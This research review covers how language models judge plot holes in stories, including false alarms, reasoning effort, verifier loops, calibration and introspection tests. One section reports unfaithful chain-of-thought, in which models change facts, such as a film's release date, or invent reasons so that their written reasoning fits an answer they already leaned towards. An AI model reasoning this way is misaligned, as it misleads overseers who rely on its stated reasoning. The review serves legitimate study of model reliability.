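OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini have settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. Sclar and colleagues report precision, which is the share of flags that are right, and recall. With equal numbers of flawed and sound stories, these give the false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

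The table shows the results for the short stories. The last two columns follow from the published figures.

| Judge | Accuracy | Localisation score | Flawed stories flagged | Sound stories flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | 0.71 | 0.65 | 44% | 3% | 1.7 |
| o1, medium | 0.70 | 0.65 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 |
| o1, high | 0.69 | 0.64 | 40% | 3% | 1.7 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.55 | 0.52 | 17% | 7% | 0.5 |
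| o3-mini, medium | 0.62 | 0.53 | 37% | 12% | 0.8 |
| o3-mini, high | 0.63 | 0.47 | 57% | 31% | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 0.66 | 0.55 | 88% | 56% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 0.73 | 0.66 | 87% | 41% | 1.4 |
| Human readers | 0.76 | 0.68 | 64% | 12% | 1.5 |

For o3-mini, more reasoning mostly lowered the threshold for flagging a story. At high effort, the model flagged 40 percentage points more of the flawed stories than at low effort, but also 24 points more of the sound ones. Sensitivity (d') did not clearly change, given a standard error of about 0.15 on each estimate. Accuracy rose mainly because the model had flagged so few stories at low effort.

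o3-mini's flags became less reliable as reasoning effort increased. About half pointed to a planted contradiction at low effort, compared with 39% at medium effort and 28% at high effort. The rest were for stories without a contradiction or pointed to the wrong lines in stories that had one.

Thinking had the opposite effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It reduced the model's false alarm rate on sound stories from 56% to 41% and barely changed how many flawed stories the model caught. Accuracy rose by seven points, with a standard error of about three. Because the same model judged the same stories with and without thinking, this is good evidence that written reasoning can also prevent invented contradictions.

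The effort setting made almost no difference for o1. The model missed more than half of the flawed stories but was nearly always right when it flagged one. It separated flawed stories from sound ones at least as well, as measured by d', as the human readers, nine students of English who judged a sample of 50. Its accuracy was lower than theirs because its threshold for flagging a story was too strict.

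Sclar and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning brings minimal gains in most cases. This fairly summarises the localisation scores for o1 and o3-mini, but leaves out how much o3-mini's threshold moved.

Prompting ordinary models to reason had no consistent effect on false positives either. Under the standard prompt, models already write an explanation before deciding, and a second version of the prompt adds a scratchpad for step-by-step analysis. With the scratchpad, GPT-4o's false positive rate fell from about 31% to 17%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 31% to 45%.

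None of these models is newer than early 2025, so the scores can't show how well a reasoning model of 2026 would do.

### Long stories

On the long stories, o3-mini at high effort had an accuracy of 0.45 and a localisation score of 0.07. The localisation score alone implies a false positive rate of at least 85%. Over 200 stories, 0.07 is 13 to 15 points, and the model earns a point for every sound story it passes, so it passed at most 15 of the 103 sound stories.

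The precision and recall in the paper's appendix give a more exact figure. A recall of 0.84 means the model flagged about 81 of the 97 flawed stories. With a precision of 0.46, those 81 made up 46% of its flags, so it must also have flagged about 95 sound stories, or 92% of them. It judged the other eight sound and located six planted contradictions, for a total of 14 points, which matches the localisation score.

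At low effort, the model flagged 16% of the flawed long stories and 13% of the sound ones. At medium effort, it flagged 37% and 26%. It barely distinguished the two kinds of story at any setting, and extra reasoning mainly made it flag more of both.

The 92% may overstate how often o3-mini invented a contradiction. Sclar and colleagues limited reasoning models to 8,192 tokens per answer, and at high effort o3-mini used more than 5,000 on average even for short stories. On long stories, it may often have reached the limit before stating a verdict. They don't explain how they scored unfinished answers. If they counted every answer without the words "No continuity error found" as a flag, some of the 95 false alarms contain no objection. The increase from 13% to 26% is less doubtful, because the model writes less at the two lower settings.

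Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had trouble with long stories. Without thinking, it wrongly flagged about 89% of the stories that had no contradiction. With thinking, that figure fell to about 72%, but the share of contradictory stories it correctly flagged also fell, from 90% to 81%.

One baseline shows how much length matters. Sclar and colleagues had a small classifier, trained to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another, compare every pair of sentences in each story. The classifier is 91% accurate on a standard test of this skill. Among stories with no contradiction, however, it flagged more than 90% of the short ones and nearly all of the long ones, roughly as expected from the calculation with 1,225 pairs. It also almost never located the planted errors. Many sentences seem to contradict each other in isolation but are compatible once a reader knows what happened between them.

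### Kinds of invented contradiction

Sclar and colleagues sort the mistaken objections into four types. Their examples come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model.

Some reported contradictions come from misreading a character's motives. In one tale, a poor woman finds a pearl in a fish. A merchant offers her as much food as she can carry, for many days, in exchange for the pearl, but he never keeps his promise. GPT-4o flagged the generous offer and the broken promise as a contradiction, although the story calls the merchant crafty and he is obviously lying.

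Others come from losing track of people or time. In one story, a widow has lost her husband and seven sons to an evil spirit, and lives with her daughter and a young son. The young son has grown up by the end, and GPT-4o objected that all her sons were dead. In "Sleeping Beauty", a countryman says that he heard about the princess some fifty years ago from his father, who had heard about her from the grandfather. That leaves time for her to have slept a hundred years, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that she had slept for only fifty.

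A third type of invented contradiction comes from ignoring the conventions of a story's genre. In one story, a faithful dog dies and later appears in court to save his master. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged his return as an error on the grounds that the story had established nothing supernatural to explain it, even though the dog talks from the beginning.

Finally, a model may misapply a story's rule. In one story, birds send a buzzard to fetch their suits of feathers, on the condition that he tries on no suit more than once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a contradiction when he tried on several different suits. Sclar and colleagues describe such mistakes as misinterpreting or overinterpreting the rules, but a literal reading of this rule would have given the right answer.

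Human readers rarely made these kinds of errors. Their mistakes came mostly from failing to notice a detail, which explains why they flagged few sound stories and missed about a third of the flawed ones.

Models make partly different mistakes when they check a summary against its source. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B to list everything in a summary that the source does not support. They examined 100 wrong objections from each model and found five main categories.

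One of their source texts, about the Apollo 11 mission, gives Neil Armstrong's age as 38 and Buzz Aldrin's as 39. It reports that they left the Kennedy Space Center on July 16, 1969, and landed on the Moon four days later. The table illustrates the categories with invented objections to this text.

| Mistake | Invented example of a wrong objection |
|---|---|
| Overlooking stated information | "The text doesn't give Aldrin's age." |
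| Missing a deduction | "The text doesn't mention a landing on July 20." |
| Treating an omission as an error | "The summary leaves out the Kennedy Space Center." |
| Reading too literally | "The summary has them taking part in the mission, but the text makes them part of it." |
| Inventing content | "The summary is wrong about the weather at the launch", when neither text mentions the weather |

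Missed deductions and omissions were the most common. The omissions are surprising because the models were prompted to check only what the summary contains. Missed deductions probably matter more for stories, which leave much for readers to work out. In the troll story, for example, nobody explains that Halvor is bluffing.

### Mistakes with more and less reasoning

These categories describe mistakes that language models make in general and don't show that written reasoning causes them. Sclar and colleagues do blame the reasoning for some errors, writing that reasoning models often settle on a wrong idea about a plot hole and pursue it until they reach a wrong verdict. However, they don't say how many errors arise this way or print a trace that shows one. The trace about Bill's walks from the study by de Langis and colleagues begins similarly, but the model partly withdraws its objection.

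Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in the same four models. Their precision and recall figures let readers calculate how many correct and wrong objections each model raised for every 100 real errors in the summaries.

| Model | Direct: correct | Direct: wrong | Step by step: correct | Step by step: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 15 | 51 | 24 |
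| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 7 | 67 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49 | 58 | 54 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53 | 53 | 54 | 38 |

Reasoning increased the number of wrong objections in two models and reduced it in the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised almost five times as many wrong objections with reasoning as without it, but it also found 41 more real errors. Gemini and Llama, which had raised the most objections without reasoning, became more selective. All four models date from 2024, and none was specially trained to reason.

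The way a task is framed can also lead models to raise wrong objections. In another test, the researchers gave the models only summaries that contained errors, and in one condition told them so. This hint lowered precision in three of the four models, for instance from 0.77 to 0.70 in GPT-4o, and raised recall by at most four points. Asking a model to find the contradiction in a story may have a similar effect.

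Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, read the reasoning traces directly, though on a different task. They asked models about sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed." Half of the sentences describe implausible events, like a mailman seating a waiter.

The researchers report that reasoning can lead models into errors on simple counting questions. In their example, the task was to count the distinct entities in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case". The answer key gives three. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered four because they counted the case as well as the three people. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2,658 tokens about the question, and its reasoning twice raised the possibility of leaving out the case.

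This example doesn't support the claim well. In the main text, Madhusudan and colleagues call four the correct answer and say the models reasoned away from it, but their appendix lists three as correct and four as every model's final answer. Four is also a sensible count, since a case is a thing, so the long trace mostly reflects uncertainty about what the question meant.

The accuracy figures are stronger evidence that reasoning can cause errors on easy questions. For plausible sentences with a single nested clause, thinking lowered Gemini's accuracy on the simplest questions, such as what the dog did, from 97% to 80%. For implausible sentences of the same length, it lowered Claude's accuracy on the middle group of questions, which includes counting, from 95% to 82.5%. Some of these losses may not be misreadings, because Gemini sometimes refused to answer when a sentence described something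 odd, and the scoring required almost exact wording.

Reasoning helped much more when sentences had more deeply nested clauses. For implausible sentences with six nested clauses, it raised Claude's accuracy on the simplest questions from 43% to 92%. This fits the theoretical argument that written steps help most when a model has to keep track of many relations in order. A model that misreads who did what in a story could easily invent a contradiction, although counting and parsing errors are not themselves invented contradictions.

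### Sound stories with real plot holes

An objection to a supposedly sound story is mistaken only if the story really is sound. Published fiction contains many slips. For example, Conan Doyle moved Dr Watson's war wound to a different part of his body in the second Sherlock Holmes story. The original stories in the benchmark may contain similar slips.

Sclar and colleagues therefore asked people to assess 145 objections that four models had raised to unaltered stories. A majority accepted 2 of GPT-4o-mini's 54 objections, 3 of GPT-4o's 37, 8 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37 and 4 of o3-mini's 17. The researchers excluded the stories with accepted objections from the final scores.

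Most of the objections were therefore mistaken, but the figure for o3-mini is very uncertain. With 4 out of 17, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. At high effort, the model flagged roughly 60 sound short stories, so this check can't have covered most of those objections. Sclar and colleagues also describe no such check for the long stories, so some of the 95 supposedly sound ones that o3-mini flagged may contain real plot holes, though it's hard to believe that nearly all do.

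Peisakhovsky and colleagues found much worse labels in the dataset they started from. It included 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as consistent with their sources. The researchers had a language model suggest possible errors, then checked the suggestions themselves. They confirmed errors in 128 of the summaries and dropped another 88 as too unclear. Under the original labels, correctly finding one of the 128 errors would have counted as a false positive. People who see a suggested error may accept it too readily, but when the researchers labelled 150 examples twice, agreement was substantial (Cohen's κ of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

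Models may also recognise famous tales from their training data and know that the original has no planted error. Sclar and colleagues tried to avoid this by having GPT-4o repair flawed stories with an explanation that removes the contradiction. Both models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did much worse when these repaired stories replaced the originals as the error-free items. Perhaps the models react to a conflict even after the story has resolved it, as people partly do when they read that Joan was wrong about Mary's diet. But nobody verified the repairs, and GPT-4o may have left some contradictions in place.

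### What a trace can show about a verdict

A reader can show that an objection in a trace is false by checking it against the story. It is harder to show that the objection led to the verdict, because the model may already have been inclined to answer "flawed" and written the objection to support that answer.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this pattern by asking questions in both directions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned correctly from the two hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they reversed the question, making the correct answer yes, the model still answered no 126 times. In the trace that the paper prints, its reasoning was that "south of" has no real meaning for places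 on different continents.

They put 4,834 such pairs of questions to 15 models and a pretrained baseline, with ten answers per question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5% on that type of question;
- the question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

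By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget on 0.04% (two pairs). In many of these cases, the model changed its facts to suit the answer, for example by giving the same film different release dates. The researchers could also partly predict the leaning from the models' activations before the reasoning began.

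Arcuschin and colleagues warn that they haven't established causation. A different wording might lead a model to recall different facts, and its answer might then really follow from those facts. Their test also detects only inconsistent behaviour, so a model can pass it and still write reasoning that doesn't match its internal process.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more unfaithful when the researchers raised its thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. It had declined to answer some questions with the small budget because it lacked information, but with the large one it wrote more and made up reasons for answering them yes or no. Across all models, however, the length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with unfaithfulness (r = 0.009).

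The same design would work for stories. A researcher could ask a model in one conversation whether a story is consistent and in another whether it contains a contradiction. If the model tends to answer yes to both, objecting to a passage in one reasoning trace and defending the same passage in the other, it is probably fitting its reasons to the answer.

Even a sincere-looking correction may have no influence. Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested individual reasoning steps in mathematics by slightly changing the numbers in a step and measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps corrupted as well, and averaged the two effects:

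score = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with corrupted context|)

The second measurement matters because a step that only confirms an earlier result may look useless until the earlier result is wrong. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a Qwen2.5 model's steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Some self-checks had almost no influence, with about 12% of them in Qwen2.5 and 21% in a Nemotron model scoring below 0.005. In one case, the self-check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the corrupted steps.

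A model that writes "this may be fine after all" about a story might therefore still mark it down because of its original objection. Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics, where changing a number is a clear intervention. For a story, a researcher could delete the objection from the trace and have the model answer again. If the verdict changes to "sound" much more often than it does after an unrelated sentence is deleted, the objection probably contributed to the original verdict.

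### Checking each objection

A second reader can reject a wrong objection, whether or not that objection caused the verdict. Sclar and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both readers. When the model reports a continuity error, another call to the model, the verifier, reads the story and the objection and decides whether the error is legitimate. The verifier is instructed to ignore apparent errors that the story or common sense resolves. For example, a character who wears a coat in one scene and not in the next has taken it off. If the verifier rejects the objection, the first model tries again until the verifier accepts an objection, the first model reports no error, or it has made five attempts in total.

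| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flawed stories flagged | Sound stories flagged | Accuracy | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories, alone | 83% | 31% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Short stories, with verifier | 63% | 15% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Long stories, alone | 77% | 64% | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Long stories, with verifier | 49% | 31% | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The verifier halved the false alarms but also rejected many correct flags. On the short stories, d' was about 1.5 without it and 1.4 with it, so the verifier made the system stricter but no better at telling flawed stories from sound ones. That can still be useful, because if 5% of stories were flawed, the share of flags that were correct would rise from about 12% to 18%. On the long stories, the localisation score improved more, mostly because the system passed many more sound stories.

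A verifier that is the same model as the first reader probably shares many of its misunderstandings. It failed to reject the objections about Halvor's bear and the fifty years in "Sleeping Beauty." A different model might catch more of these mistakes, but Sclar and colleagues didn't test one.

They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier to look for plot holes in texts written by language models. It flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. Most flags on the originals are probably false alarms, so the 45% must include many too, and the 14-point difference is better evidence that summarizing adds errors. Some of the errors are clearly real. In one summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dragon that is asleep for a year chases the hero, because the summary leaves out the scene in which his brothers wake him. But a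 summary also leaves more for the reader to infer, so the detector has more chances to miss a deduction and report a contradiction that isn't there.

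## Confidence studies and what they show about metacognition

Wrong objections to a story would do less harm if the model had low confidence in them, because an editor could then skip them or check them first. Confidence studies test whether models can distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones. Most of these studies use trivia, mathematics or short classification tasks rather than stories, but they are the most direct evidence on whether models have metacognition.

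### Monitoring and control

In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described metacognition as an exchange between two levels. The lower level does the task, for example recalling a name. The upper level keeps track of how the task is going (monitoring) and can change how the lower level proceeds (control). A student is monitoring when she feels unsure of an answer, and exercising control when that feeling makes her go over her working again.

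A model can assess its confidence in an answer without acting on that assessment. For example, it may report 30% confidence and still submit the answer without a second attempt. It may also double-check every answer, regardless of its confidence. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that many researchers use "metacognition" more loosely, for any method in which a model reflects on its output and revises it.

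Monitoring is also a separate ability from doing the task well. A model that answers only half the questions correctly may identify exactly which answers are wrong, and so monitor better than a model that answers 95% correctly but cannot identify its errors.

### Calibration, AUROC2 and meta-d'

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

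ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates the weakness of expected calibration error (ECE) with two invented models. One outputs 90% confidence for every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help users find its mistakes. The other is right 80% of the time, and outputs 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 percentage points, but users can remove every mistake by discarding the answers with 60% confidence.

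AUROC2 measures metacognitive sensitivity. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives four correct answers with confidences of 90, 80, 80 and 60, and two wrong answers with confidences of 80 and 50. Compared with the wrong answer at 80, the correct answers score 1, ½, ½ and 0. Compared with the one at 50, they all score 1. The total is 6 over eight pairs, so AUROC2 is 0.75.

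Servajean and Servajean (2026) explain in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that AUROC2 is hard to compare between tasks or models because a judge who is better at the task also has better information on which to base confidence. Meta-d' accounts for this. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the judge's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the judge's actual d' gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers.

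The table shows three invented judges of stories who can state only high or low confidence.

| Judge | d' | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | AUROC2 | meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 59% | 14% | 0.73 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 59% | 36% | 0.62 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 1 | 59% | 36% | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |

For Ana, the evidence of a flaw averages +1 in flawed stories and −1 in sound ones, with a standard deviation of 1. She answers "flawed" if the evidence is above 0 and is highly confident if it is more than 1 away from 0. In a flawed story, the evidence is above 0 in 84% of cases and above 1 in 50%, so she is highly confident in 59% (50/84) of her correct answers. The evidence is below 0 in 16% of cases and below −1 in 2.3%, so she is highly confident in only 14% of her wrong answers.

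Ben judges stories as well as Ana does and much better than Cleo, but his confidence is no more informative than Cleo's. Ben and Cleo have the same AUROC2, even though Cleo uses all the information she has and Ben doesn't.

Meta-d' assumes a task with two possible answers, such as "flawed" and "sound". Cacioli first applied it to open-ended trivia questions and later withdrew those results. With no two fixed answers to choose between, d' and meta-d' both had to come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. The revised study from July 2026 uses a measure from information theory instead:

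I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, and I is the part of this uncertainty that knowing the confidence removes.

### Measurements of self-knowledge

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three tasks, each with two possible answers. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted from it. The models gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each answer. Each task used at least 10,000 sentences, so the estimates are unusually precise.

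The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence ratings reflected much but not all of the information behind their answers. AUROC2 mostly tracked task performance (its rank correlation with d' was 0.9). It was misleading in one comparison, where DeepSeek had a higher AUROC2 for sentiment than Mistral had for speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

GPT-5, which reasoned before answering, had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek, which didn't. The difference was 0.16 for sentiment and 0.21 for speech and writing, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute it to reasoning.

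High accuracy can make a model's self-knowledge look better than it is. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and its claims to know or not know matched its actual performance 90.7% of the time. If it had always claimed to know, its claims would have matched 92.7% of the time. To correct for this, they counted "yes, I know" as a hit if the answer was correct and a false alarm if it was wrong, and calculated d' from the two rates. d' was 0.68 for Gemini, 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

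The way researchers mark answers can also distort the results. In the first versions of Cacioli's study, which tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the least accurate model, Mistral, had the most informative confidence. But the automatic scorer had marked many of Mistral's long answers wrong even though they contained the correct name. With corrected marks, Mistral dropped to third place, and accuracy no longer predicted how informative a model's confidence was. On one set of trivia questions, knowing a model's confidence removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were correct. That is enough to be useful, since keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2 9B. Confidence here was the average log probability of the answer's tokens, and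 the models did not reason in writing.

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, used texts with conflicting evidence, which are closer to contradictory stories. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, read invented case descriptions and decided whether a patient's memory problems came from an Alzheimer-type disorder or from depression. Its overall AUROC2 was 0.876, but it made only seven errors. Five of them occurred in the nine trials where the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's but also contained signs of depression. The model's confidence averaged 73% in those trials, although it was right in only four. The nine trials used only three different cases, each in three prompts, so the result is at most a hint that models are overconfident about texts with conflicting evidence.

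### Whether reasoning improves self-knowledge

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how well calibrated reasoning models are. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al.) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei et al.) found that reasoning models were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident.

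These results can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models, whereas Mei and colleagues compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model and a reasoning model both state 95% confidence, but the ordinary model is right 60% of the time and the reasoning model 80%. The reasoning model is much better calibrated, entirely because it is more accurate, but it is still overconfident by 15 points.

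The findings on longer reasoning are harder to reconcile. Yoon and colleagues followed confidence through individual traces and found that calibration improved as the reasoning went on. Calibration got worse when they removed passages in which the model explored alternatives or backtracked. Mei and colleagues instead studied the effect of deeper reasoning overall. If a model has not found a solution yet, continuing gives it new information about whether it will succeed. Once it has found one, further reasoning may only add arguments for the same answer. Confidence could therefore become more accurate until the model finds a solution and too high afterwards. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

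Mei and colleagues also asked models to examine their own reasoning traces before stating their confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Better calibration is not the same as better metacognitive sensitivity. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a study by Sha and others in which long traces raised accuracy but made it harder for models to assess themselves. Small models that had learned to imitate a larger model's traces also became less sensitive. The survey also covers a study by Barkan and others in which reasoning models were no better than ordinary ones at predicting whether they would succeed at a task. Reasoning also pushes safety filters' scores towards certainty, even when the verdict is wrong.

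Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, compared nine models before and after they reasoned about 100 problems involving text, code and images. Before solving each problem, the model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it felt that it knew the answer, without doing any calculation. After writing out its reasoning and answer, it rated its confidence that the answer was correct. The table shows seven of the models.

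| Model | AUROC before solving | AUROC after solving | ECE after solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.408 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.455 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.298 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.518 |
| Trinity | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.481 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.528 |

In five of these models, confidence after solving separated correct answers from wrong ones better than confidence before solving. Trinity is one of the two exceptions, but it solved only four of the 100 problems, so its AUROC values are unreliable. For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.05, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance.

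The overall pattern suggests that working on a problem gives models information about how likely they are to answer correctly, but it doesn't show that this information comes from the written reasoning. Models give the second rating after both the reasoning and the answer, so the answer alone might provide it. Having models answer without reasoning and then rate their confidence would test this.

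The table also shows that calibration is a poor guide to sensitivity. GPT-OSS was the best of the seven at ranking its answers, but its stated confidence was off by 41 points on average. When Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to convert the model's two ratings into a probability, the error fell to about 6 points.

Unanswerable questions are more like contradictory stories, because the model has to detect that something is wrong with the text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing information and unknown answers. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science. One possible cause is that this training rewards correct final answers and rarely includes problems with no answer. The models compared had different training,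 so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the written reasoning.

In the plot-hole tests, more reasoning made o3-mini raise more objections. This difference may be because the model was asked for an error, which encourages it to find one instead of looking for an answer as it would with an ordinary question.

### Acting on confidence

Cao and colleagues also tested whether models put more work into problems they are unsure about. They divided the problems into three groups by confidence and compared the length of the reasoning. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, but several open models wrote more. The researchers conclude that models have useful self-knowledge but don't use it to control their reasoning.

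However, length is an imperfect measure of control. A sensible solver works hardest on problems where effort is likely to help, rather than on obvious or hopeless ones. A model that stops early because it recognises that a problem is beyond its abilities would also write little when its confidence is low.

The researchers then supplied the missing control by fitting a classifier to Claude Sonnet 4.6's two confidence ratings and using it to decide whether the model should try a problem again. A retry included the previous answers and the model's reasons for doubting them, but not the earlier reasoning. After several attempts, the model picked the best one. Accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, and the average cost per problem rose from $0.29 to $0.78.

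Much of this gain may come from having more attempts. In a smaller test with 100 problems, Sonnet solved 44.0% in one attempt and 47.0% with the full system. With the same average number of attempts but random decisions about when to retry, it solved 45.7%. The difference between random and confidence-based retries is far too small to be reliable with 100 problems. On the full set, however, the confidence-based system averaged 2.4 attempts and scored higher than a method that gave every problem four attempts and had a model combine them into a final answer, which reached 53.7%.

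Confidence varied much more between problems (standard deviation 0.270) than between attempts at the same problem (typically 0.048). The ratings therefore mainly reflect how hard a problem seems and contain little information about whether a particular answer is right. Orgad and colleagues' probes likewise predicted errors fairly well before the model had written an answer. If the same holds for stories, an editor could use low confidence to identify stories that are hard to judge, but not to decide which of the model's objections to ignore.

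Servajean and Servajean tested a different kind of control by warning models that one of the two answers would have very serious consequences if wrong. GPT-5 became much more reluctant to give that answer in all three tasks. Its criterion was below −0.6 with a warning about one answer and above 0.6 with a warning about the other. DeepSeek and Mistral also mostly shifted in the right direction, but by less. This shows that models can adjust their threshold to the stakes, but not that they use their own uncertainty to do it, because a model could also follow the warning by giving the safer answer more often.

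### Direct tests of introspection

A model can predict its mistakes without access to its internal states. For example, it may predict an error because the question is about an obscure subject, and an outsider could make the same prediction. Researchers testing introspection therefore look for knowledge that the model could not get from the text.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models could detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it while the model was processing an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. It almost never reported an injected thought when there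 was none. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own text.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier activations, the model more often said it had meant to write the word. This suggests that its answer depended partly on those activations, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation.

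Liu and colleagues call models' ability to detect injected concepts fragile. They also describe experiments in which models learned from examples to report, and sometimes change, some of their activations, though this worked for only a small part of what the activations represent. A model might therefore be able to report one internal signal but not another, so detecting injected concepts doesn't show that it can report that a cheeseburger was unexpected.

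Training can also improve self-knowledge. Park and colleagues repeatedly made many copies of a model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the changes in the better copies. A copy received one point for a correct answer, and another if it claimed to know the answer when it was right or claimed not to know when it was wrong. Without the point for correct answers, a model could score well by answering everything wrong and claiming not to know.

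This raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to about 0.75. The 3-billion-parameter model, which had started at 0.601, also became better at answering "I don't know" in a format it had not seen in this training. Its d' for self-knowledge rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That doesn't mean it has better metacognition than they do, because this d' isn't adjusted for ability at the task and the models made very different mistakes. GPT-5.2 got 15% of the questions wrong, while the small Qwen model got 49% wrong, probably including many that were easy to recognise as too hard.

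To test whether the model was only recognising familiar subjects, the researchers taught the smallest Qwen model facts about fictional events, then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia. Its d' for the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model consults its internal state. The other figures weaken this conclusion. The model answered 51.09% of the fictional questions correctly, so if it had always claimed not to know the answer, it would have been right about itself on the other 48.91%. Its actual claims were right on 48.97%. A d' of 0.65 is compatible with that only if the model almost never claimed to know an answer, in which case the result depends on very few questions.

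### People who miss contradictions

In *The Illusion of Knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked people to look for contradictions in short texts. Many missed them, even when the conflicting sentences were next to each other, and still rated their understanding as high.

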